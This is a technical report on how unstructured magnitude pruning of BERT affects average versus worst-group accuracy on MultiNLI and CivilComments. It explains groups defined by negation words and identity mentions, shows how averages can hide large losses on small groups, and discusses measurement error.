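# Unstructured Magnitude Pruning in BERT Text Classifiers: Worst-Group Accuracy Compared with Average Accuracy

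## BERT text classifiers, groups and the two accuracies

Magnitude pruning compresses a neural network by setting its smallest weights to zero. Engineers usually judge the result by accuracy over a whole test set, which can hold steady while the network gets worse on a small group of examples. This report covers the pruning of BERT, a language model from Google that developers adapt to sort text into categories. It compares how much accuracy the classifier loses over all test examples with how much it loses on the group where it does worst, as more of BERT's weights are set to zero.

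The most direct measurements come from an appendix to *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* by Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2023), a study of many ways to compress BERT. Their model, two main datasets and way of dividing the data into groups come from earlier work.

### BERT and fine-tuning

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a network that turns a passage of text into vectors, using the words on both sides of each word as context. The base version has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, the numbers set during training; Gee and colleagues report 109 million for their copy. Most of these parameters are weights, the multipliers inside the layers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random, blanked out most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals. They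 also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither task needs human labels, so they could use 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

Fine-tuning, the second stage, turns the pretrained network into a classifier. A special marker goes in front of every input, and after the twelfth layer the vector at that marker, a list of 768 numbers, represents the input as a whole. Call it C. The developer adds one new layer, a table of weights W with one row of 768 numbers for each possible label. Multiplying C by each row gives one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

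p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

With three labels, the new layer adds 2,304 weights to the existing 109 million. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, old and new, using examples that people have already labelled.

Training needs a measure of error to reduce. For a single example the loss is −log p(correct label), which is about 0.1 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90% and about 2.3 when it gives it 10%. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights θ that make the average of this loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

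J(θ) = (1/n) × Σ loss(x_i, y_i; θ)

Here x_i is the i-th text and y_i is its label. Every example has weight 1/n, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the training data supplies 1% of the terms in the sum.

Gee and colleagues fine-tuned their models in this standard way, with early stopping and up to five passes through the training data on each of the two main datasets. They repeated every run with five seeds (random starting points) and report the averages.

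BERT is still used for classification, although much larger language models have appeared since 2018. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-type models with prompted large models on four benchmark datasets and found the fine-tuned models better when cost and response time were considered alongside accuracy. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) also recommends fine-tuned BERT-type models when the input is limited in length and the output is a label. Reducing cost is also the usual reason for pruning a model.

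### Two tasks

The first task is natural language inference. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. In an invented example, the premise is "Every shop on the street closed on Sunday." The hypothesis "At least one shop closed on Sunday" must be true, so the label is entailment. "The shops closed because of a holiday" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral. "Half the shops stayed open on Sunday" must be false, so the label is contradiction.

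MultiNLI is the dataset for this task. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The dataset has 433,000 pairs, split almost equally among the three labels. The collection method matters below because the crowdworkers knew which label they were writing each hypothesis for.

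The second task, toxicity detection, is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. The invented comment "Whoever wrote this article is a moron" would qualify. Another invented comment, "My Muslim neighbours organised the street party this year", would not, but a classifier may flag it anyway. Borkan and colleagues explain that models learn the simplest associations that predict the labels, and that toxicity models have learned to associate the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity.

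Their comments became the CivilComments dataset. The commonly used version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for classifiers that face a different mix of data in use than in training. This version holds about 450,000 comments. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and a majority vote set its label. Crowdworkers also marked which demographic identities each comment mentions. These marks do not indicate the author's own identity.

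### Groups, and the shortcut in the counts

A group is a combination of a label and an attribute, a property of the text that should not determine the label. For MultiNLI, the attribute is whether the hypothesis contains one of the negation words "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The three labels and two attribute values make six groups. Because the list has only these four words, a hypothesis whose only negation is "not" or "didn't" counts as "no negation".

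The table gives the number of examples that Gee and colleagues list for each group. The hypothesis for the shop premise is invented. The last column gives the group share, the fraction of test examples in the group.

| Group | Invented hypothesis | Training | Validation | Test | Group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, no negation | Half the shops stayed open on Sunday. | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 | 28.0% |
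| Contradiction, with negation | Nothing on the street closed on Sunday. | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 | 5.4% |
| Entailment, no negation | At least one shop closed on Sunday. | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 | 32.7% |
| Entailment, with negation | No shop on the street stayed open on Sunday. | 1,521 | 613 | 886 | 0.7% |
| Neutral, no negation | The shops closed because of a holiday. | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 | 32.3% |
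| Neutral, with negation | The shops on the street never open on Sundays. | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 | 0.9% |

In the training data, 14,671 hypotheses contain a negation word. Of these, 11,158 (76%) are contradictions, 14% are neutral and 10% are entailments. The labels are close to even among hypotheses without a negation word, with contradictions at 30% and the other two at about 35% each. A negation word is therefore good evidence for "contradiction" in this dataset, although the meaning of "never" does not make a sentence contradict the one before it. Such a feature is called a shortcut, or spurious correlation, because it predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. The groups "entailment, with negation" and "neutral, with negation" go against the pattern and are by far the smallest.

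The shortcut probably comes from the way the crowdworkers wrote. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that workers relied on quick strategies, and that adding a negation was a common way to write a false sentence. To measure how much these habits reveal about the label, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which gets 35% right. It got 54% right on MultiNLI's matched test set (the pairs from the kinds of text that also appear in training) and 52% on the mismatched set. Negation is only one of the clues behind that result, and an infrequent one, since 84% of the contradictions in the training counts above contain none of the four negation words.

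A classifier does not necessarily learn every pattern in its training data. To test which patterns a classifier uses, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used one language model to remove a suspect surface pattern from examples while preserving the relation between the two sentences, and a second to check the rewrites. They then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. For BERT it fell for nine of ten patterns, and the method recovered the known negation bias without anyone specifying it in advance. For RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but a different training recipe, it fell for only six patterns, and removing the patterns tied to contradiction did not lower it. BERT therefore relies on negation words, but a similar network trained on the same examples can avoid doing so.

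Minimising average loss would push a network to favour "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears, because this lowers the loss on 11,158 training examples and raises it on 3,513. The network can avoid this trade-off by learning what the sentences mean. Except in *UNMASK*, the errors fall roughly where this explanation predicts. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that the worst MultiNLI group for ordinarily trained models tends to be "neutral, with negation". This is not quite the smallest group, so size alone does not determine which group has the lowest accuracy.

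For CivilComments, Gee and colleagues use a single attribute, which is whether the comment mentions any of eight demographic identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black, White). Combined with the two labels, this attribute gives four groups.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 25,159 | 72,373 | 54.1% |
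| Non-toxic, with identity | 90,337 | 14,966 | 46,185 | 34.5% |
| Toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 2,111 | 6,063 | 4.5% |
| Toxic, with identity | 17,784 | 2,944 | 9,161 | 6.8% |

Toxic comments make up 16% of the training comments that mention an identity, twice the 8% among those that do not. The two toxic groups are small mainly because only 11% of all training comments are toxic. The non-toxic comments that mention an identity, which the shortcut would harm, form the second-largest group. In MultiNLI, by contrast, the small groups are the ones in which relying on a negation word would give the wrong label. A change in worst-group accuracy may therefore have different causes on the two datasets.

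*WILDS* itself scores classifiers on 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of identity and label, so its results are not comparable with those from the four groups above.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Let f(x_i) be the label that the classifier gives to test example i, and let 1[f(x_i) = y_i] equal 1 when that label is correct and 0 when it is not. With n test examples, of which n_g belong to group g:

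average accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(x_i) = y_i], summed over all test examples

accuracy on group g = (1/n_g) × Σ 1[f(x_i) = y_i], summed over the examples in g

worst-group accuracy = the smallest of the group accuracies

Some papers report worst-group error, which is one minus the worst-group accuracy. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the highest error rate in any group.

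Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced worst-group accuracy to this line of work in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They wanted to train networks to minimise the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, and needed a measure to match. They also defined the six MultiNLI groups. When they fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way until it fitted the training data almost perfectly, it classified 82.5% of all test examples correctly and 65.7% of those in the worst group. Its training accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group, so it had fitted the rare examples, and the 17-point gap came from a failure to generalise to new ones.

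Measuring accuracy on a small group requires a large test set. MultiNLI's official test set could not be used because its labels are not public and the online leaderboard does not break scores down by group. Sagawa and colleagues instead pooled the public data, shuffled it, and assigned 50% to training, 20% to validation and 30% to testing. This gave the "entailment, with negation" group 886 test examples, whereas the same share of the original public development set of 20,000 pairs would be about 140. Liu and colleagues kept this split, and Gee and colleagues adopted it from them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists identical training and validation counts, so results published several years apart use the same groups.

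Gee and colleagues compute the worst-group accuracy of each run and then average it over the five seeds. The worst group can differ between runs, so the published figure may average accuracies from different groups.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the researcher divides the data. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of automatic prompt improvement, groups MultiNLI examples by the premise's genre and does not use negation to define groups. A classifier can be about equally accurate on fiction, travel guides and telephone calls and still fail on neutral sentences that contain "never".

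## How magnitude pruning removes weights from BERT

An engineer who prunes by magnitude needs only the weights. No text enters the choice of what to remove, so labels and groups affect it only through the training that gave the weights their values. Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Pick a target sparsity, the share of weights to set to zero.
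2. Rank the weights by absolute value and find the threshold with that share of them below it.
3. Set every weight below the threshold to zero.
4. Continue training, so that the surviving weights can recover lost accuracy.
5. Optionally, raise the target and go back to step 2.

In code, step 3 uses a mask, an array of zeros and ones with the same shape as the weights. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, write the pruned network as f(m ⊙ θ), where θ is the weights, m is the mask and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

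Take an invented layer with four inputs and two outputs, and prune it to 50% sparsity.

| | Weights | Mask | Pruned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.42, −0.03, 0.10, −0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.42, 0, 0, −0.25 |
| Output 2 | −0.07, 0.31, −0.02, 0.18 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0.18 |

The eight weights, in order of absolute value, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.10, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.42. Pruning removes the four smallest, so any threshold between 0.10 and 0.18 works. For the input (2, 1, −1, 1), the dense layer outputs 0.46 and 0.37, and the pruned layer outputs 0.59 and 0.49.

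Training then adjusts the survivors. With learning rate η and gradient g (the slope of the loss as each weight changes), a simple update is

θ ← m ⊙ (θ − η × g)

The mask holds the removed weights at zero. In the example, changing −0.25 to −0.38 and 0.18 to 0.06 would restore both original outputs. The same changes would not exactly restore the outputs for most other inputs, so further training adjusts the remaining weights to minimize the loss over the training data.

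### Why two "60% sparse" models can differ

The percentage of weights removed depends on which weights the researcher counts. Each of BERT's 12 Transformer layers has six large weight matrices. Four belong to attention, which moves information between words, and two belong to a feed-forward network, which processes each word's vector separately. Together, these matrices hold about 84 million of BERT's roughly 110 million parameters. Most of the rest are in the embedding table, which stores a starting vector for every word piece. Liu, Meng and colleagues did not prune that table and report sparsity relative to the 84 million, so 60% sparsity in their work means about 50 million zeros, or 46% of the whole model. Gordon and colleagues also pruned the embedding table, so their 60% means about 65 million zeros.

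Magnitude pruning can use one threshold per weight matrix, which gives every matrix the same sparsity, or one threshold for the whole network. Gordon and colleagues used one per matrix. They found that the weights in each matrix roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and suggested that a single threshold might work about as well because the spreads are similar. The spreads they report cast some doubt on this. In the first layer, the standard deviation is 0.043 for the query and key matrices, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and 0.029 for the value matrix, which determines what information it draws from them. For normal distributions with these spreads, a threshold that removes 60% of the query weights removes about 79% of the value weights.

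*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee et al., 2026) reports this imbalance in OPT-125M, a text-generating model of about BERT's size. At 70% sparsity, a single magnitude threshold removed nearly all the weights from the value and attention-output matrices but left the query and key matrices relatively dense. The model also predicted text less accurately than it did when each layer had its own threshold.

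Another choice is whether to reach the target in one cut or several. In iterative magnitude pruning, as Liu, Meng and colleagues ran it, each cut removes 10% of the original weights and training continues between cuts, so 60% sparsity takes six cuts. Gradual schedules use many smaller cuts. A common one raises sparsity quickly at first and then slows down:

sparsity at time t = target × [1 − (1 − t/T)³]

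Here T is the length of the pruning phase. With a target of 80%, sparsity reaches 70% halfway through the phase and rises by the remaining ten points in the second half. These last cuts damage the model most, because the small weights are already gone.

Researchers can prune the pretrained network and then fine-tune what remains, or fine-tune first, prune, and train again. Gordon and colleagues found that fine-tuning first did not improve accuracy, even though it could enlarge the weights that the task needs. Accuracy was the same for both orders at 60% sparsity, and at 80% it was 1.6 points lower when they fine-tuned first. Fine-tuning changed fewer than 6% of the pruning decisions and, on average, moved a weight by no more than about 4% of the magnitude ranking. Pretraining therefore determines most of the mask, which would be nearly the same for a toxicity classifier and an inference classifier.

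After pruning, researchers can keep the surviving weights at their trained values or rewind them, which means resetting them to earlier values. Suppose a weight is 0.30 after pretraining and 0.34 after fine-tuning. If it survives pruning, researchers can continue from 0.34, or reset it to 0.30 and fine-tune the pruned network from there. Liu, Meng and colleagues used rewinding to test the lottery ticket hypothesis, the proposal that a large network contains small subnetworks that can match its performance when trained alone.

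Gee and colleagues ranked the weights within each layer. They don't specify whether the embedding table counts as a layer, how many times they pruned, or when. In their separate experiments on removing whole attention heads, they trained, pruned and retrained, and they probably did the same with individual weights.

### Why small weights often go cheaply

A layer multiplies each input by a weight, so a weight near zero adds little to the output for an input of ordinary size. Training also tends to leave unneeded weights small. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, so weights drift towards zero unless gradient updates restore them because they help to lower the loss.

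Almost none of this drift happens during fine-tuning. Gee and colleagues used no weight decay on MultiNLI and weight decay of 0.01 on CivilComments, with a learning rate of 0.00001. On CivilComments, each step therefore shrinks a weight by one part in ten million. Five passes through the training data take about 84,000 steps, so a weight changed only by decay would lose less than 1% of its size. The difference in weight decay is unlikely to explain why pruning affects the two datasets differently.

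A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives a more exact account. If pruning changes weight i by Δw_i, the change in loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ Σ g_i Δw_i + ½ Σ Σ H_ij Δw_i Δw_j

where g_i is the gradient for weight i and the numbers H_ij describe the curvature, meaning how the gradients change as the weights move. Setting a weight to zero means Δw_i = −w_i, so the first-order estimate for one weight is −g_i w_i. For a given gradient, a weight of 0.02 changes the loss by a twentieth as much as a weight of 0.40.

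But gradients differ between weights, so a small weight with a steep gradient can matter more than a large one with a shallow gradient. The first-order estimate also stops being useful once training has converged, because the average gradients are then close to zero. Jang and colleagues used it to rank weights in OPT-125M and got worse results than with magnitude alone.

With the gradients near zero, the curvature term dominates. If one also ignores interactions between weights, removing weight i increases the loss by ½ H_ii w_i². Magnitude gives the same ranking as this formula only if every weight has the same curvature. Removing a weight of 0.05 with curvature 100 increases the loss by 0.125, while removing a weight of 0.20 with curvature 2 increases it by 0.04, yet magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight first. Jang and colleagues got better results by ranking weights on an estimate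 of this second-order increase than on magnitude at both sparsities they tested, 70% and 90%. The loss here is an average over all examples, and the curvature can differ between groups, as a later section discusses.

The square in the formula helps explain why pruning does little harm at first and much more later. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the smallest 40% by magnitude account for only about 4% of the sum of squared weights. The smallest 60% account for 13%, the smallest 80% for 35% and the smallest 90% for 56%. The expansion also becomes less reliable as sparsity rises, because it assumes small changes, and heavy pruning removes tens of millions of weights.

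Unusually large inputs cause a different failure. Suppose the third input in the worked example is −10 instead of −1. The first output of the dense layer is then −0.44, but the pruned layer still gives 0.59, because pruning removed the weight of 0.10 on this input. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2025) links magnitude pruning's poor record in large language models to such outliers, a few features with far larger values than the others in the same layer.

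### Average accuracy as BERT loses weights

In an early study, Gordon and colleagues systematically tested this procedure on BERT. They pruned the pretrained model to sparsities from 0% to 90%, raising the sparsity gradually over 10,000 steps of further pretraining, and continued pretraining for another 90,000 steps. They then fine-tuned each pruned model on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests: MNLI (another name for MultiNLI), QQP (whether two questions are duplicates), QNLI (whether a passage answers a question), SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). As a control, they repeated the experiment, pruning randomly chosen weights instead.

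The table gives accuracy in percent on the development sets, using the best of four learning rates.

| Sparsity | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | Mean of five | Mean, random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.1 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| 10% | 83.3 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 87.2 | 86.3 |
| 20% | 83.3 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 79.1 | 87.1 | 84.7 |
| 30% | 83.3 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 79.5 | 87.1 | 83.3 |
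| 40% | 83.0 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 86.7 | 81.2 |
| 50% | 82.6 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 77.4 | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| 60% | 81.8 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 75.9 | 85.6 | 75.6 |
| 70% | 79.5 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 83.9 | 71.6 |
| 80% | 75.9 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 69.1 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| 90% | 64.8 | 81.1 | 71.7 | 80.3 | 69.1 | 73.4 | 65.7 |

Accuracy stays flat up to 30% or 40% sparsity and then falls, slowly at first. On MNLI it drops by 1.3 points at 60% sparsity, 7.2 points at 80% and 18.3 points at 90%. At 80% sparsity, the drop is 3.6 points on QQP and 10 points on CoLA. CoLA accuracy is 69.1% in every heavily pruned run, which suggests that those classifiers give every sentence the same label.

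Removing a random 40% of the weights, as a control, lowers accuracy about as much as removing the smallest 80%. By the calculation above, these remove similar shares of the sum of squared weights, 40% and 35%. The smallest 60% hold 13% of that sum, and the mean accuracy after removing them (85.6%) falls between the results for 10% and 20% random pruning. So up to about 80% sparsity, accuracy follows the sum of squares of the removed weights far more closely than their number. At 90%, it drops further than this pattern would imply.

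Pruning could hurt accuracy by erasing what pretraining stored in the weights, or by leaving the network too small to fit the task. To separate these effects, Gordon and colleagues set the same weights to zero but let them change again during fine-tuning. This made almost no difference up to 60% sparsity, which suggests that lost pretraining knowledge is the main cause. At 80% sparsity, MNLI accuracy was 78.6% when the zeroed weights could change and 75.9% when they stayed fixed, so a lack of capacity accounts for part of the damage there. The comparison is imperfect because the models with free weights also trained for more passes through the data.

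### What the zeros save

Setting weights to zero does not by itself make a model smaller or faster. A zero in an ordinary weight matrix takes up as much memory as any other number, and the processor still multiplies by it. Gee and colleagues therefore saw no reduction in model size from unstructured pruning. When they removed 80% of the attention heads instead, the model shrank from 438 to 347 megabytes.

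To save memory, the software must store only the surviving weights and their positions, which also take up space. In *MACKO*, Macko and Boža (2025) compress the positions and supply a matching routine for graphics processors. They report that, between 30% and 90% sparsity, this saves both memory and time compared with ordinary dense matrices. Jang and colleagues used this routine on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, at 95% sparsity. Text generation ran 3.2 times as fast, and memory use fell from 13.6 to 2.2 gigabytes.

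These gains may not carry over to a BERT classifier. The routine multiplies a matrix by one vector at a time, which suits a model that generates text one word piece at a time. BERT processes all the words of a text together, and often many texts at once. Macko and Boža leave even small batches to future work.

### How magnitude pruning compares with newer methods

Most recent pruning research is on large language models, where the usual baselines are Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda multiplies each weight's absolute value by the size of its inputs, measured on a sample of text, and ranks the weights by this score. In the outlier example above, Wanda would keep the weight of 0.10, because its score of 0.10 × 10 is the highest in its row. SparseGPT uses second-order information to choose which weights to remove, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

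*Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares all three on LLaMA-2-13B without retraining. The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The dense model scores 4.57.

| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.59 | 4.60 | 4.59 |
| 30% | 4.82 | 4.79 | 4.78 |
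| 50% | 6.37 | 5.59 | 5.63 |
| 60% | 11.22 | 7.02 | 7.74 |
| 70% | 275.23 | 45.77 | 18.04 |

The methods are nearly equal up to 30% sparsity, but magnitude pruning is clearly the worst from 50%. The gaps are larger on other models. At 50% sparsity on Qwen2.5-72B, Yu and colleagues measured an average accuracy over several tasks of 41% after magnitude pruning and 74% after Wanda. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3.1-70B at 60% sparsity kept 35.5% of its capability after magnitude pruning, 64.6% after Wanda and 71.4% after SparseGPT. However, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports that magnitude pruning did less damage than Wanda to the small model Gemma 3 1B at 20% to 40% sparsity.

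Retraining after pruning removes much of the difference between magnitude pruning and methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT. At 70% sparsity on LLaMA-2-7B, Jang and colleagues measured perplexities of about 44,000 for magnitude pruning, 70 for Wanda and 26 for SparseGPT. After equal retraining, the perplexities were 7.72, 8.06 and 7.74. Magnitude pruning still did worse in some models at higher sparsity. At 95% on LLaMA-2-13B, its perplexity after retraining was 45, compared with 19 for Wanda and 16 for SparseGPT. Wagner and colleagues also found that adjusting the surviving weights narrowed the gaps, more so in larger models. In the smallest model they compared, with about 0.5 billion parameters, magnitude pruning remained almost four points of accuracy behind Wanda.

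BERT is smaller still, but engineers normally train it after pruning, so the results with retraining are more relevant. Perplexity may also exaggerate the harm to a BERT classifier, which makes a single choice among a few labels. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that pruned language models often keep most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions but fail at text generation, where small errors accumulate from one word to the next.

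Studies of BERT suggest that magnitude pruning works reasonably well but is not the best method. Liu, Meng and colleagues generally got better results by learning the mask through training, although magnitude pruning sometimes did better at 90% sparsity. *How to Prune Your Language Model* (2023) attributes the poor results of earlier magnitude baselines on BERT mainly to badly designed pruning and fine-tuning schedules, and reports that a better schedule improved some of them by more than 20 points. Kurtic and Alistarh (2022), in *GMP*, found that well-tuned gradual magnitude pruning beat the published results of some more advanced methods. They warn against concluding that magnitude is the better criterion, because the same schedule also improved the leading second-order method.

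## What an average conceals about a small group

The accuracy figures for pruned BERT in the previous section are averages over whole test sets. Gordon and colleagues found that accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only 1.3 points at 60% sparsity. A loss of that size could be spread evenly across groups or fall mostly on one, and the average does not show which.

### How a group's loss enters the average

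Let s_g be the group share of group g and a_g the accuracy on that group. The group supplies n_g × a_g correct answers. Adding these up over all groups and dividing by the number of test examples gives

average accuracy = Σ s_g × a_g

Pruning changes the classifier but not the test set, so the shares stay fixed. Subtracting the dense model's average from the pruned model's average gives

change in average accuracy = Σ s_g × (change in a_g)

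This is exact if every test example belongs to exactly one group. That is true of the six MultiNLI groups and the four CivilComments groups, but not of the 16 overlapping groups in *WILDS*.

The group "neutral, with negation" contains 1,148 of the 123,712 MultiNLI test examples (0.93%). If its accuracy falls by 20 points, the classifier makes about 230 more mistakes and the average falls by 0.0093 × 20 = 0.19 points. The same fall in "entailment, no negation" would lower the average by 6.5 points. The three groups without negation words contain 93% of the test examples, so average accuracy on MultiNLI mostly measures performance on hypotheses without those words.

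The same equation limits how much a group can lose. Suppose the average falls by L points and no group improves. Every group then contributes either a loss or nothing, so no group's contribution can be larger than the total:

s_g × (loss of group g) ≤ L, and therefore loss of group g ≤ L / s_g

The table applies both calculations to MultiNLI.

| Group | Group share | Fall in the average if the group loses 20 points | Largest possible group loss if the average falls by 0.5 points |
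|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, no negation | 32.7% | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Neutral, no negation | 32.3% | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Contradiction, no negation | 28.0% | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Contradiction, with negation | 5.4% | 1.1 | 9.3 |
| Neutral, with negation | 0.93% | 0.19 | 54 |
| Entailment, with negation | 0.72% | 0.14 | 70 |

An average loss of half a point therefore rules out a serious loss in the large groups but is compatible with a 54-point loss in "neutral, with negation". If the dense model classifies 64% of that group correctly, the group's accuracy could fall to zero and lower the average by only 0.6 points. A larger average loss, such as the 1.3 points above, is thus compatible with any loss in this group.

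The limit also applies to worst-group accuracy, even if pruning changes which group is worst. The new worst group was at least as accurate as the old one before pruning, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall by more than the new worst group's accuracy does. When no group improves, worst-group accuracy can fall by at most L divided by the smallest group share.

The limit no longer holds if other groups improve. A gain of 0.19 points across all other MultiNLI examples would leave the average unchanged despite a 20-point fall in "neutral, with negation".

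Gee and colleagues report such a case on CivilComments with a different compression method, dynamic quantization, which stores weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. It lowered average accuracy from 92.96% to 92.48%, a loss of 0.48 points, and worst-group accuracy from 52.22% to 36.96%, a loss of 15.3 points. The smallest group has 4.5% of the test examples, so if no other group had improved, worst-group accuracy could have fallen by at most 10.6 points. It fell by more than that, so at least one group must have become more accurate. The non-toxic groups are the most likely to have improved, because they make up 89% of the test set and would be classified more accurately if the network labelled fewer comments toxic. In another of their experiments, which replaced BERT's word pieces with a vocabulary fitted to the comments, average accuracy rose by 0.02 points while worst-group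 accuracy fell by 1.9.

### How precisely a small group can be measured

Reporting each group's accuracy separately solves the problem of the average but introduces another, because a small group gives a less precise measurement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test examples as a random draw from a much larger population of possible examples. The measured accuracy then differs from the accuracy on the whole population by a typical amount called the standard error:

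standard error = √[a × (1 − a) / n]

For an accuracy of 64% measured on 1,148 examples, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,148), or 1.4 points. About 95% of samples of this size would give a figure within 2.8 points of the true accuracy. The standard error of the average over all 123,712 examples is only 0.11 points. A 20-point fall in accuracy on "neutral, with negation" changes that average by 0.19 points, which is not much larger than its standard error.

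A group with a hundredth as many examples has only ten times the standard error. Very small groups are common when researchers combine several attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a diabetes dataset in which almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 examples. At 64% accuracy, a group of 25 examples has a standard error of 9.6 percentage points.

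The formula assumes that the examples are independent. Miller found that the standard error can be three times as large when many questions concern the same passage. This matters less within a MultiNLI group because two hypotheses with the same label normally have different premises, although one crowdworker may still have written many of the hypotheses.

Comparing a dense and a pruned model involves two measurements. If the models had separate test samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.4² + 1.4²), or 2.0 points. In practice both models classify the same examples, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference example by example. Let b be the share of the group that only the dense model gets right, and c the share that only the pruned model gets right. The change in accuracy is c − b, and

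standard error of the change = √{[b + c − (c − b)²] / n}

If pruning adds errors on 6% of the 1,148 examples and corrects errors on 4%, accuracy falls by 2 points with a standard error of 0.9 points. The fall is about twice its standard error, but it would look like noise if the two accuracies were treated as coming from separate samples. This paired calculation requires each model's answer to every example, which a table of accuracies does not include. Without those answers, a change of two or three points in this group is hard to interpret, though sampling error could not explain the 24-point fall that Gee and colleagues report for MultiNLI at 80% sparsity.

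### Why more seeds do not remove the error

Averaging over several seeds reduces the variation from training, but every run uses the same 1,148 test examples. If those examples happen to be harder than usual, averaging does not correct for it.

Miller separates the two sources of error for a language model that answers each question several times. The same reasoning applies approximately to a classifier trained from K seeds. Let x_i be the probability that a newly trained classifier gets example i right. The variance (the square of the standard error) is

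variance of measured accuracy = [Var(x) + E(σ²) / K] / n

Here Var(x) measures how much difficulty varies between examples, and E(σ²) measures how much the answer to a typical example varies between runs. Only the second term shrinks as K grows. A seed can also make a classifier better or worse on many examples at once, which adds a further term that more seeds also reduce.

In Miller's worked example, the probabilities x_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. For a group of 1,148, the standard error is 1.5 points with one run and 1.0 with five, and it stays above 0.85 however many runs are added. BERT classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights probably agree more often than this example assumes, in which case extra seeds help less.

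Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) show in *The MultiBERTs* what can happen when a study counts only one source of error. They pretrained BERT 25 times from different seeds and used the resulting models to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. On a test covering 60 occupations, the bias score was 0.26 when they continued BERT's pretraining on text with swapped pronouns and 0.19 when they used such text from the start, where lower is better.

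To test whether this difference was reliable, they repeatedly resampled the seeds and occupations and recalculated the scores. The second method failed to do better in 0.5% of the draws when they resampled only the seeds. It failed in 13% when they resampled both seeds and occupations, so a researcher who considered only the seeds would have been far too confident in the difference.

Accuracy on a small group can vary widely between seeds. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT from three seeds and tested it on MultiNLI's matched development set, where the "neutral, with negation" group has only 87 examples. Accuracy on this group, the worst of the six, averaged 62.07% with a standard deviation of 4.14 points. Each example is worth 1.15 points, so the mean is 54 correct answers and the standard deviation is between three and four answers. The choice of test examples adds further uncertainty.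 A single run at this accuracy has a standard error of 5.2 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 52% to 72%.

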